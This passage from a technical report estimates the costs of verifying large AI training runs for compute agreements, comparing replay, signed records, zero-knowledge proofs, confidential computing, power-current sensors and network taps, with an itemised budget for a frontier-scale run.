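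*OVIG*'s 14.3% excludes the computing needed to set the limits. The paper suggests using five intervals, as an example. If each were 2,000 steps long, repeating them on ten types of GPU would take as much computing as 10% of the run, although the developer could reuse the limits for similar runs. Reusing them can increase false rejections. The false-rejection rate stayed at or below 0.1% when the researchers changed the hardware, the passage length or the layers trained, but one change of dataset raised it to 1.1% per interval. At that rate, an honest trainer would have a 24% chance of at least one false rejection over the 25 intervals of a 5% audit. *OVIG* also gives the committee access to the data and weights, so the 14.3% doesn't include any protection for trade secrets.

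*SciCheck* reports a very different figure: checking costs 1.7 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again. Its models are tiny, with about 300,000 parameters in the main cost test, and each trains in seconds on one H100-class GPU:

| Model | Training once | Full verification | Replaying ten segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for particle-physics data | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s |
| Image classifier | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s |
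| Image-compressing autoencoder | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s |

The last column explains most of the gap between the two studies. In *SciCheck*, replay alone amounts to about 2% of a training run for the physics classifier, 5% for the autoencoder and 13% for the image classifier, close to the share of steps replayed in each case. The rest of its total is mainly a complete reference run, which the verifier carries out independently to learn what statistics honest training produces and how much tolerance to allow. *SciCheck* counts that whole run toward a single submission, while *OVIG* needs only short calibration runs and leaves them out of its total.

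The reference run also added little in these tests. Most detections of cheating came from replay, and no statistical test could distinguish honest runs from ones whose trainer had copied genuine statistics to hide skipped training. A verifier of a frontier run could not afford a full reference run, so the overhead of replay alone is the more useful figure.

*SciCheck* also shows that a loose tolerance can let skipped training steps go undetected. The image classifier's calculations did not repeat exactly, and its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 means that the trainer skipped the whole segment. In one case the trainer had computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because the error of 0.58 was below that verifier's limit of 0.65. Deterministic training would have let the verifier set a much stricter limit. It adds a few per cent of overhead for the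 developer, but it also makes false accusations against the developer less likely.

### Signed records without replay

Logging takes far less time if nobody repeats the computation. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service that fingerprints the dataset, settings, software environment and finished model, then signs a record of them. Producing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds for training jobs that lasted from 13 to 231 seconds. That is 3% of the shortest job and less than 0.2% of the longest. The tests varied the length of training but not the size of the dataset, and larger files would take longer to fingerprint.

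The low cost depends on trusting the service. Customers cannot run their own code on it, because code that could interfere with the recording would make the signature worthless. They must choose from approved workflows, which so far cover only simple classification and regression tasks in one software framework. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge this restriction as the main drawback. Frontier developers constantly write new training code, so someone would have to approve each change, which could easily cost more than the signatures. Many also control their own training systems, which leaves no neutral service to do the signing.

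One record per job also provides little information about what happened during the job. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose fingerprinting six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. They put the slowdown at 1.6–3.3% with a basic program and hope to reduce it to 0.5–1.5% with a better one.

Checking signed records can also take staff time. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that blocks or quarantines AI models and other components whose records are missing or suspicious. They plan to measure how long the gate delays components, how many false alarms it raises and how much work quarantined items create for people, but have not yet published results.

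### From one chip to thousands

*OVIG* and *SciCheck* each timed replay on a single GPU, where the verifier can load a checkpoint and start at once. The reference model's weights would fill the memory of eleven H100s, and the optimiser's running averages would need more. If exact repetition requires the original number of chips, as AMD's guide suggests, replaying even a short segment could require up to 16,384 of them. The verifier would then have to borrow the developer's cluster, perhaps interrupting the run, or use software that reproduces the original order of additions on fewer chips. The small-model results don't include the cost of either option.

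Hardware faults are another problem that rarely appears in small tests. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to the estimates Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use. They expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. *OVIG*'s modelled run would take only about 33 chip-hours, so it would probably have none. Deterministic settings cannot prevent these faults, and a replay on healthy chips will not match the faulty original. The verifier has to investigate each mismatch, and a cheat could try to blame a deliberate change on a fault.

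The models tested are also simpler than many at the frontier. Large models often use a mixture of experts, in which a routing program sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When the routing decision is close, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, and the results then differ by far more than rounding. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, since one changed word alters the rest of the answer and therefore the data the model learns from. *OVIG* found that honest differences stayed within its limits with about a billion trained weights instead of 25 million. That is encouraging for ordinary models, but it doesn't test mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning.

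*OVIG*, *SciCheck* and *AIBoMGen* measure machine time and storage but not the hours engineers spent making each system work. On a model that trains in seconds, an engineer can fix a failed replay and try again at almost no cost. On a run that costs about $1.5 million a day, the developer has to find such problems in advance or pay for idle chips while someone looks for the cause.

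## Measured costs of cryptographic proofs, attested hardware and outside sensors

Replay makes the verifier repeat part of the training and usually requires access to the data and weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and physical sensors avoid the repetition. Proofs and confidential computing take up time on the developer's machines, while sensors don't slow the machines but create work for the verifier's staff.

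### Proving every operation

To prove a computation, the developer first rewrites it as equations between whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve. Each multiplication becomes an equation of the form a × b = c. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters performs around 10^13 multiply-and-add operations when it reads 2,048 tokens. Training also needs a backward pass, which adds more operations. The developer has to supply and commit to every intermediate result, so the data behind a proof is far larger than the model.

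Exponentials and similar functions don't reduce to a few multiplications, so the developer publishes a table of valid input-output pairs and proves that every pair it used is in the table.

The verifier checks the equations together using a protocol called sumcheck, which confirms a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds of random challenges. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The developer still has to process all billion terms, so it bears most of the cost. AI chips are also poorly suited to producing proofs, because they are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use 256-bit numbers.

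The best-known measurements for large language models come from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system since renamed VeriLoRA. It covers LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. On one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, proving a single training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, for a total of about 13 minutes in the slowest case.

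Xia and colleagues ran the same software on their own A100 and varied the length of the passage:

| Parameters | Passage (tokens) | Proving one step | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 12 s |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76 s | 18 s |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 s | 13 s |
| 13 billion | 512 | 95 s | 20 s |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 47 s |

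The last of these needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has, and finished only on an 80-gigabyte one.

For the smaller model, they calculate that proving took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the ordinary step. That looks too high for a whole model, because it implies an ordinary step of 23 milliseconds for the longest passage, while an A100 at its theoretical peak would need about 180 milliseconds. Either the multiple is inflated or both timings cover only part of the model. The roughly thousandfold slowdown they give for the original tests is more plausible.

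Even a thousandfold slowdown rules out proving every step of a large run, since the $100 million reference run would need about $100 billion of computing. Proving a random sample of steps would cost less, but proving 299 steps of a million-step run would still take 30% as much computing as the run itself, compared with about 3% for replaying segments.

Proofs do not reduce the verifier's computing either, at least in this software. Checking the proof took 40 seconds, while a verifier with the data and weights could rerun the 2,048-token step on the 7-billion-parameter model in perhaps half a second. Liao and colleagues report checks of two to four seconds, which is probably still slower than a rerun. The extra computing allows the data and weights to stay secret. Another system in Xia and colleagues' survey does better by folding the proofs of many steps into one certificate. It needs 17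 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, and the verifier can check the result in under 0.2 seconds.

Faster software may help less than hoped, because the computing time comes from several sources. Xia and colleagues made four improvements to a different proof system, which reduced its time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. They also describe a GPU design that made sumcheck eight times as fast but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. They reviewed twenty hardware accelerators, and the designers had tested only three of these on machine learning, all with small image models.

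Fine-tuning with LoRA is also an easy case. The large weight matrices never change, so the developer can commit to them once, and Xia and colleagues found that proofs about them took about 11.5 seconds regardless of the passage's length. In pre-training, every weight changes at every step, so the developer would have to keep renewing those commitments. The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured also round the model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values, whereas developers train in floating point. Developers would have to switch to a format that the proof supports, and nobody knows how well that works for large models. The whole-run proof system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would have to avoid nearly all of this extra computation to stay within a single-digit overhead.

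### Proving one property

A developer can spend much less by proving a narrower claim than that the whole computation was correct. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a passage of 512 tokens, generating the proof took 131 seconds on one A100, or about seven cents of chip time at a rental price of $2 an hour. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second. The cost does not depend on the number of training steps.

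Such a proof does not show how the model reached its score, so it could not enforce limits on training such as a compute cap, a ban on reinforcement learning or a data filter.

Narrow proofs take little computation mainly when they concern the finished model. A second system covers the training process, proving that the developer followed a privacy rule at each step by limiting the influence of each example and adding the declared amount of random noise. This took between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per example on a single processor core, so the total time grows with the number of examples. The largest model had 11.2 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the 13-billion-parameter models.

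### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing requires the verifier to trust the chips' manufacturer instead of mathematics. The main processor runs the training software inside a protected virtual machine and encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator never holds. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode and encrypts all data sent between it and the processor. On Blackwell, the successor to Nvidia's H100 generation, the GPUs also encrypt the data they send each other.

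When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved program's. These checks take very little computing, but the signature only identifies the software. To enforce a data filter or a compute cap, the approved program has to do the filtering or counting itself, and someone has to inspect each new version before the developer can use it.

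Arithmetic inside the chip has almost no overhead. Yin and Wang (2026) measured matrix multiplication on a B300, a Blackwell chip, at 99.8% of its normal speed in *The Serialized Bridge*. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips, which large training runs do constantly.

### What protection costs in training

Two companies that work on confidential computing published training benchmarks in June 2026, both on machines with eight GPUs. For Confidential.ai, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, timed training steps with the protection on and off. For Tinfoil, Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured lost throughput, which the table converts into extra time. (A machine that does 20% less work per hour needs 25% longer.)

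| Source | Chips | Training task | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | The same model, 8-bit | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | Mixture of experts, 43 billion | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma, 31 billion, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | The same model, LoRA | 48% |
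| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama, 70 billion, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | The same model, LoRA | 42% |

The H200 is an H100 with more memory. If the results for training all the weights applied to the reference run, protection would add $11 million to $27 million to its cost. The developer would bear this cost as extra chip time and delay. Little of it would be for electricity, because the chips spend the extra time waiting.

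The two companies disagree about the cause. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between GPUs takes 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, even for tiny messages, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on the H200, which doesn't encrypt that traffic. They attribute the delay to a fixed setup time in Nvidia's firmware. Sending a command from the processor to the GPU also took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4.

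The H200 result is hard to explain if encryption is the main cause, so fixed overheads probably matter a good deal. They would also explain why LoRA does worst, since it does less arithmetic per step and fixed overheads therefore take up a larger share of its time. Frontier models do much more arithmetic per step, which suggests that on a single machine their overhead would be nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

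In an earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured much larger slowdowns. Nvidia had not yet released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so they imitated the encryption in software. Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Sending the same data in fewer, larger batches cut the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times.

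The real hardware is clearly much faster than the imitation, but the study is still useful for how the work grows. In the method they tested, n GPUs that combine their results k times per step perform

4 × k × (n − 1)

rounds of encryption or decryption on each GPU. For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, with k = 142, that is 1,704 per step. On eight GPUs it is 3,976, and the average slowdown in their tests rose to 16 times.

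### From one machine to thousands

All of these results come from single machines, but the reference run would need 2,048 machines with eight GPUs each. GPUs in different machines normally send data straight to the network. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Meta's network for Llama 3 gave each GPU up to 50 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this restriction affects training, and nobody else seems to have published a figure. The effect could easily be larger than anything in the table.

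Newer hardware may narrow the performance gap. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises Vera Rubin NVL72, a protected system of 72 GPUs, as performing nearly as well as unencrypted machines. A run on 16,384 chips would still need 228 such systems and protected links between them. Asad and Grunseid also mention an emerging standard that would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, but their test machine did not support it.

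On the older chips, the developer can also trade security for speed by using Nvidia's protected mode for eight H100s or H200s, which does not encrypt data passing between the GPUs. That may be acceptable for a customer who worries about a cloud company's software, but it gives less assurance to a verifier checking a developer that owns the building and can open the machines.

Some of the slowdown is a software problem that the developer can pay engineers to fix. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34% to 39% when a single B200 answered users' questions with standard software, and a loss of under 1% with adapted software, tested on a different model. Encrypted traffic between GPUs caused a smaller loss that their software changes could not remove. The tools engineers use to time work inside the GPU could also leak secrets, so protected mode turns them off, which makes it harder to find the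 cause of a slow run.

Confidential computing can also support replay. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that saves intermediate results during training and later recomputes random samples of them in protected hardware. This adds 11% to 36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the system stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, so a million examples would require roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

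### Listening to a chip's power supply

A sensor outside the chip works with existing chips, needs no change to the developer's software and does not slow that software down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often systems that detect training from power use raise false alarms.

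*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a coil clamped around the supply cable of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current, at about 200,000 readings per second. Software divided the recording into five-second windows and summarised the pattern of the current in each with 25 numbers. A statistical model learned the patterns of permitted activity, which here meant answering prompts or sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different. The model was given no examples of training.

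It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training Kimpson had disguised. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes in the test, the shortest of which lasted about five seconds, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

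This is a very good result for a single chip, but one false alarm every 8.8 hours adds up quickly across a large cluster. If each of 16,384 chips raised alarms at the same rate, the verifier would receive

16,384 / 8.8 ≈ 1,860 alarms an hour

or about 45,000 a day. Suppose that a person needs ten minutes to look into each one. The verifier would need 310 people on duty at every moment, and about 1,300 on the payroll to cover nights and weekends. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about $24 million over the 67 days of the reference run.

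The false-alarm rate is uncertain. The one false alarm came while the chip was idle, as it was for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson monitored declared inference for less than half an hour without an alarm, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, or about 103,000 an hour across the cluster. For the cluster to average one false alarm a day, each chip would have to average one every 45 years. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing a single chip, but a month of records from a large cluster that the verifier trusted would provide much of the evidence needed.

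Because training a large model occupies many chips at once, a verifier's software could ignore isolated alarms and call a person only when, say, 50 chips raise one together. If each alarm lasts ten seconds, then at 1,860 alarms an hour about five chips are in alarm at any moment, and 50 would almost never coincide by chance. This works only if the false alarms are independent. A software update could change the current on thousands of chips at once, which would look much like the start of a hidden training run. Kimpson tested one chip and one small model, with 168 million parameters, so the experiment cannot show how often that would happen.

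### What an alarm means

An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the developer did not declare. When the chip ran ordinary calculations unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not establish guilt. The inquiry also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, who have to explain what the chip was doing.

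The sensor also provides narrower evidence than replay or proofs do. It can help show that chips declared as idle or serving customers are not secretly training a model. The experiment counted all training as forbidden, so it is unknown whether the sensor could distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one. It does not reveal what the training data contains.

The verifier pays for the sensors and for handling their output. At two bytes per reading, 16,384 sensors would produce about 570 terabytes a day, so on-site computers would have to summarize the data immediately and keep only the summaries.

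Someone also has to make reference recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of these recordings, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading. With a short reference recorded on one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier would therefore have to witness recordings of every declared task over several days, and occasionally run known training to confirm that the monitor still reacts to it. Kimpson did not test how this effort grows with the number of declared tasks. A company that serves dozens of models and replaces them every few months would have to repeat the recordings for each model.

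## Estimates for a frontier-scale run, stage by stage

The measurements so far come from small models or a handful of chips. The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues includes an itemised budget for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which gives an idea of what full-scale checking might cost the developer. Most of the budget rests on untested assumptions.

### How the design checks a run

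Before training, the developer writes a machine-readable specification of one complete training step. It lists the operations in every layer, the number formats, the way the chips share the work, and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. The developer then publishes one fingerprint:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ R(dataset) ‖ R(initial weights) )

H is the fingerprint function, R is the root of a Merkle tree, and ‖ joins values end to end. If the developer has agreed to a rule such as a compute cap, it adds a fingerprint of the limit. The specification stays secret, but the public records show the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

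The fingerprint could still describe a run that the developer does not intend to carry out. So the verifier picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step from the initial weights and proves that it followed the specification.

During training, the chips fingerprint their intermediate results at every step. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, they read about 35 gigabytes across the model's 126 layers. The fingerprints form a chain, so the developer can't alter one later without invalidating the ones after it.

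A developer could, however, make up a consistent chain for a run that never happened. The design therefore needs a network tap, a device that the developer doesn't control and that copies and fingerprints the data passing between servers. As a weaker stopgap, the verifier could rely on network cards that certify their own software.

Once the chain is complete, the verifier reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check. For each selected step, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the step on ordinary chips, and feeds the results to a proof program. The program compares the results with the fingerprints and recalculates only the selected numbers. Each proof also includes the running total used to enforce the compute cap.

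The running total is only as good as the declared size of the model and dataset. A developer that secretly trains a wider model will have weights that don't fit the Merkle tree it declared. Extra layers break the chain of fingerprints between layers, and extra steps show up as more exchanges between servers than the chain has links. If the developer trains on α times the declared data, Q random checks of the input catch it with probability

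P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks are enough to catch a doubling of compute with 99% probability, and 49 are enough to catch a 10% increase. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute cap this way costs $15,000 to $25,000 in total, not including the cost of making the run checkable.

### The budget for a $100 million run

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | $1.6–8.2 million | Measured on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight chips |
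| Fingerprints during training | $0.5–1.5 million | Estimate that assumes a faster program than the current one |
| Proof at the start | About $1,000 | Estimate for a small batch |
| Sampled proofs | About $326,000 | Estimate |
| Storage for 100 copies of the weights | About $50,000 a year | Estimate |
| Running total for the cap | Under $1,000 | Estimate |
| Total | About $2–10 million (2–10%) | |

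Determinism makes up most of the total and is the only item that has been measured, though on a model less than a fiftieth of the size. With the existing, slower fingerprinting program, the total would be about 4–12%.

The price of each proof is uncertain too. The budget assumes that checking one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, but the number could be from 50 to 150. It also assumes that one chip can prove a million equations a second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. Doubling the price of each proof would add only about $0.3 million, so the total depends more on the number of proofs.

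The $326,000 pays for 10,000 checks of a single operation at $12 each, 500 checks of one pass through a layer at $60 each, 100 checks of six layers in a row at $360 each, and ten checks of a complete step at $14,000 each. This mix would almost certainly catch a developer that ran different code in 1% of the steps, because about 100 of the single-operation checks would fall in those steps. It would probably miss a developer that altered just one operation in 1% of the steps. The ten complete-step checks would miss the change nine times in ten, and the smaller checks would help only if they covered the altered operation.

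Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 500 to 1,000 complete proofs, at a cost of $7–14 million, to guard against narrow cheating of this kind. The budget doesn't include these proofs, and adding them would bring the total to about 9–24%. A single bad step would still usually go undetected, since 1,000 samples from a million steps have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. The single-digit figure is therefore reasonable for a compute cap but too low for a rule that a developer could break with a few small changes.

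The budget also leaves out the network taps, because it counts only the developer's overhead. With one tap for each of the reference run's 16,384 chips, every $1,000 in the price of a tap would add about $16 million in equipment, although the same taps could serve many runs. The budget also excludes the cost of engineers to write the specification and keep it consistent with the training code. Because Meta changed its data mixture during training, a similar run would also need a way to amend the original commitment.

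### How the estimate can be so much lower than earlier ones

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would multiply it by 1.02 to 1.10, hence the claimed gap of five orders of magnitude.

Part of the saving comes from checking results instead of repeating the calculation inside the proof. The chips train in their normal arithmetic, and purpose-built circuits in the proof program check it directly. Checking each multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, compared with about 1,000 processor cycles if ordinary software imitated it inside the proof system.

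Sampling saves much more. A typical matrix multiplication produces 2,048 × 16,384 results, or about 33.6 million. The program recalculates 4,605 of them, about one in 7,300. If at least 1% of the results are wrong, the chance of missing all the wrong ones is about 10^−20.

Even after this, a complete proof would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. That estimate is for a training step of just 2,048 tokens, which a single H100 could train on in about 12 seconds. The proof therefore takes around two million times as much chip time as the training it checks. The total is low only because the verifier would request very few of these proofs.

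The reference run's steps would also be much larger than that. Spreading 15.6 trillion tokens over a million steps gives 15.6 million tokens per step. Most of the proof would cost the same, because the program would still check a fixed number of results. But each value in the weight update is a sum over every token in the step, so checking the same number of these values would raise the cost of a complete proof from $14,000 to roughly $3 million. The verifier could avoid most of this increase by checking the contributions of a few randomly chosen machines, but it would then see less of each step.

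### Storage

The budget covers the 100 most recent copies of the weights:

100 × 810 GB = 81 TB

Keeping a copy from every step of a million-step run would take

1,000,000 × 810 GB = 810,000 TB = 810 PB

At the budget's storage price, that would cost about $500 million a year, five times the cost of the run. So the developer has to delete old copies, which limits when the verifier can ask for them. If a million steps take 67 days, 100 steps take less than ten minutes. A verifier that relied only on the 100 latest copies would have to choose its samples and get what it needed within that time, about 10,000 times in a row. The design treats a missed deadline as a failure to comply, so an honest developer could fail because of a network fault.

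It would be more practical for the verifier to select steps every few minutes and for the developer to keep the copies from those steps until it has made the proofs. Storing a thousand copies would take 810 terabytes and cost about $500,000 a year. The developer could instead save occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it would have to repeat 500 steps on average for each request, so a thousand requests would take half as much computing as the original run.

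The 81 terabytes also leaves out the optimiser's running averages. There are two per weight, at four bytes each, and saving them too would increase storage fivefold, to 405 terabytes. That is still affordable, at about $250,000 a year. Write speed may be a bigger problem, because saving the weights alone at every step means writing about 140 gigabytes a second for the whole run.

### The ledger for a whole run

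The budget covers only the pre-training of a dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose this case because it is the simplest and because all later versions of a model start from it. The table adds rough figures for the rest of a modern run, calculated from published parts with the reference run as the base.

| Stage or feature | In the budget? | Effect on the cost |
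|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Only the dataset's fingerprint | No estimate |
| Dense pre-training | Yes | $2–10 million |
| Mixture of experts | No | Up to $2.3 million more for proofs |
| Layers split across the chips in a server | No | Up to $6–10 million more for determinism |
| Independent witness inside each server | No | Perhaps $11–27 million more |
| Several data centres | No | More taps and staff; no estimate |
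| Reinforcement learning | No | About $3.4 million for every $20 million spent on it |
| Evaluation | No | No estimate |

The design could check a data filter by drawing random items from the dataset and running a public classifier on them inside a proof. This would test the finished dataset, but not the trial models or the models that wrote or labelled some of the data. If the rule covered those models, they would need their own records.

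In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer also has to record which experts handled each token and prove that the router chose them correctly. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, uses eight experts per token, so a check of one result has to cover all eight. Even if every proof cost eight times as much, the $326,000 estimate would rise to only $2.6 million, and the real increase is probably smaller because each expert is much smaller than a full layer. Matching network traffic to the model's calculations is harder, because the route changes with every token.

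Splitting layers within a server could add 6–10% overhead because the chips have to sum their partial results in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a custom program that could remove this overhead, but they haven't tested it on a full training run.

Network taps can't see the traffic inside a server. Confidential computing might provide a trusted record of that traffic, but today's version lacks the right interface and is too slow. If a future version slowed training as much as current protected modes do when developers train all of a model's weights, it would add $11–27 million to the cost of the run. A run that needed both confidential computing and the slower form of addition could cost roughly 19–47% more than an unchecked one.

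Verifying a run that spans several data centres requires taps on links that different companies or governments control. Someone then has to reconcile records from clocks that are slightly out of sync and decide what happens when one site's records are missing. Most of the cost is equipment and staff, which the verifier pays for, but the developer would pay for any delay.

Reinforcement learning is the most important gap for current models. The developer would have to fix the random seeds so that the model can reproduce its answers, and prove that it trained the model on those answers. If half the spending goes on generating answers, LMSYS's 34% slowdown would add $3.4 million to every $20 million spent. If another model scores the answers, the verifier also needs evidence about how the developer trained that model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with mathematics and code,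 where a simple program can score the answers.

Larger runs would not necessarily have a higher percentage overhead. The costs of determinism and fingerprinting grow with the run, but the number of proofs doesn't have to, so proofs would take up a smaller share of a $1 billion budget unless the model were much larger.

### Three years for software, six to ten for chips

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. They put special verification chips six to ten years away, because manufacturers would have to design, test, produce and certify them, then install them across whole clusters. Both estimates are the researchers' own judgements, and a working proof of concept is an earlier milestone than chips in every data centre.

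The 36-month timeline also depends on solving several problems at once. Engineers need a faster deterministic form of attention and a fixed format for the data that chips exchange, so that a tap's record can be matched with the developer's. That may require Nvidia's help or a modified version of its communication software. Taps also need to be faster, because a modern link carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second and Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card can fingerprint only about 10.

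The greatest risk is the proof. Nobody had yet proved the backward pass of a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use, even for a model with a million parameters. If this can't be done at a reasonable cost, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to rethink the design. The budget would then be a poor guide to the cost of a working system.

Replacing chips would be expensive as well as slow. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the reference run's 16,384 chips would cost about $490 million, nearly five times the run's budget. A developer already planning to buy new chips would pay much less, which is a good reason to add security features to new generations and use other methods for the chips already in place.

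### Adding checks to existing data centres

Baker and colleagues describe six ways, or "layers", to verify an agreement. Each is meant to check the whole agreement on its own, including whether a country has hidden data centres, so the others can still work if one has a weakness.

| Layer | What governments or companies would have to set up | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Stronger designs, and perhaps new chips | Early versions exist, but are probably possible to hack |
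| Network taps | Up to one tap per chip, and secure computers for analysis | Needs engineering and a reliable method of analysis |
| Power and other physical sensors | Up to one sensor per chip, and secure computers for replay | Sensors can be simple; the analysis is unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe meeting places, protection and rewards | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Interviewers and agreed limits on questions | Could start soon |
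| National intelligence | Existing agencies | Already in use |

The cost of taps depends heavily on where they are installed. Between servers, a tap has to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, and engineers could fit one to existing equipment. Between individual chips, the rate is closer to a terabyte a second, and the connections are proprietary and often built into the same package as the chip. That is too much data to store in full, so these taps would have to sample the traffic. Using one sensor or tap per rack reduces the number of devices but makes it easier to hide a small violation.

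The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and a developer hiding a large violation would have to keep many of them quiet or unaware. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to, so a similar scheme would make its largest payments only after a violation was proven. But Baker and colleagues can't say how well these methods would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team, and AI may reduce the number of people needed for a violation.

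Research spending has been small compared with the task. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for one leading family of tamper-resistant devices in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. Together, these sums are about what it would cost to check a single $100 million run under the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

In a draft for MIRI, Naci Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install much sooner. Taps fingerprint the traffic on the links into and out of a group of servers, and the developer keeps the original data. When the verifier selects a sample, the developer feeds that data into a sealed room in its own data centre. Three separate clusters repeat the work there, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the room unless the clusters agree. The room may need only three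 server racks.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. These are design goals rather than estimates. Much of the basic equipment exists. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. But nobody has built the hard-wired version of one essential part, a filter that stops servers from hiding messages in their network traffic. The system also needs guards, inspections and shielding against radio and power-line signals.

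An optional check fills a machine's memory with random data to show that nothing else is stored there. This takes tens of minutes for a group of servers, and wiping the solid-state drives as well would take hours. Stopping every chip in the reference run for half an hour would waste about $31,000.

The design works better for running finished models than for training them. A group of a few hundred chips can answer users' questions with little data from other chips, so a tap on the group's external link captures most of the relevant traffic. In a training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster links inside it.

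Replaying samples in a small room might still be practical. A step of the reference run takes 16,384 chips about six seconds, so a rack of 72 similar chips could repeat it in about 22 minutes, and 299 steps in under five days, if the model fit in the rack's memory. This assumes the verifier can use the same type of chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware could take 10,000 times as much computing, which would lengthen the 22 minutes to five months. Cankaya proposes using ordinary, untrusted AI chips controlled by a very simple trusted device that never gives them the developer's claimed result.

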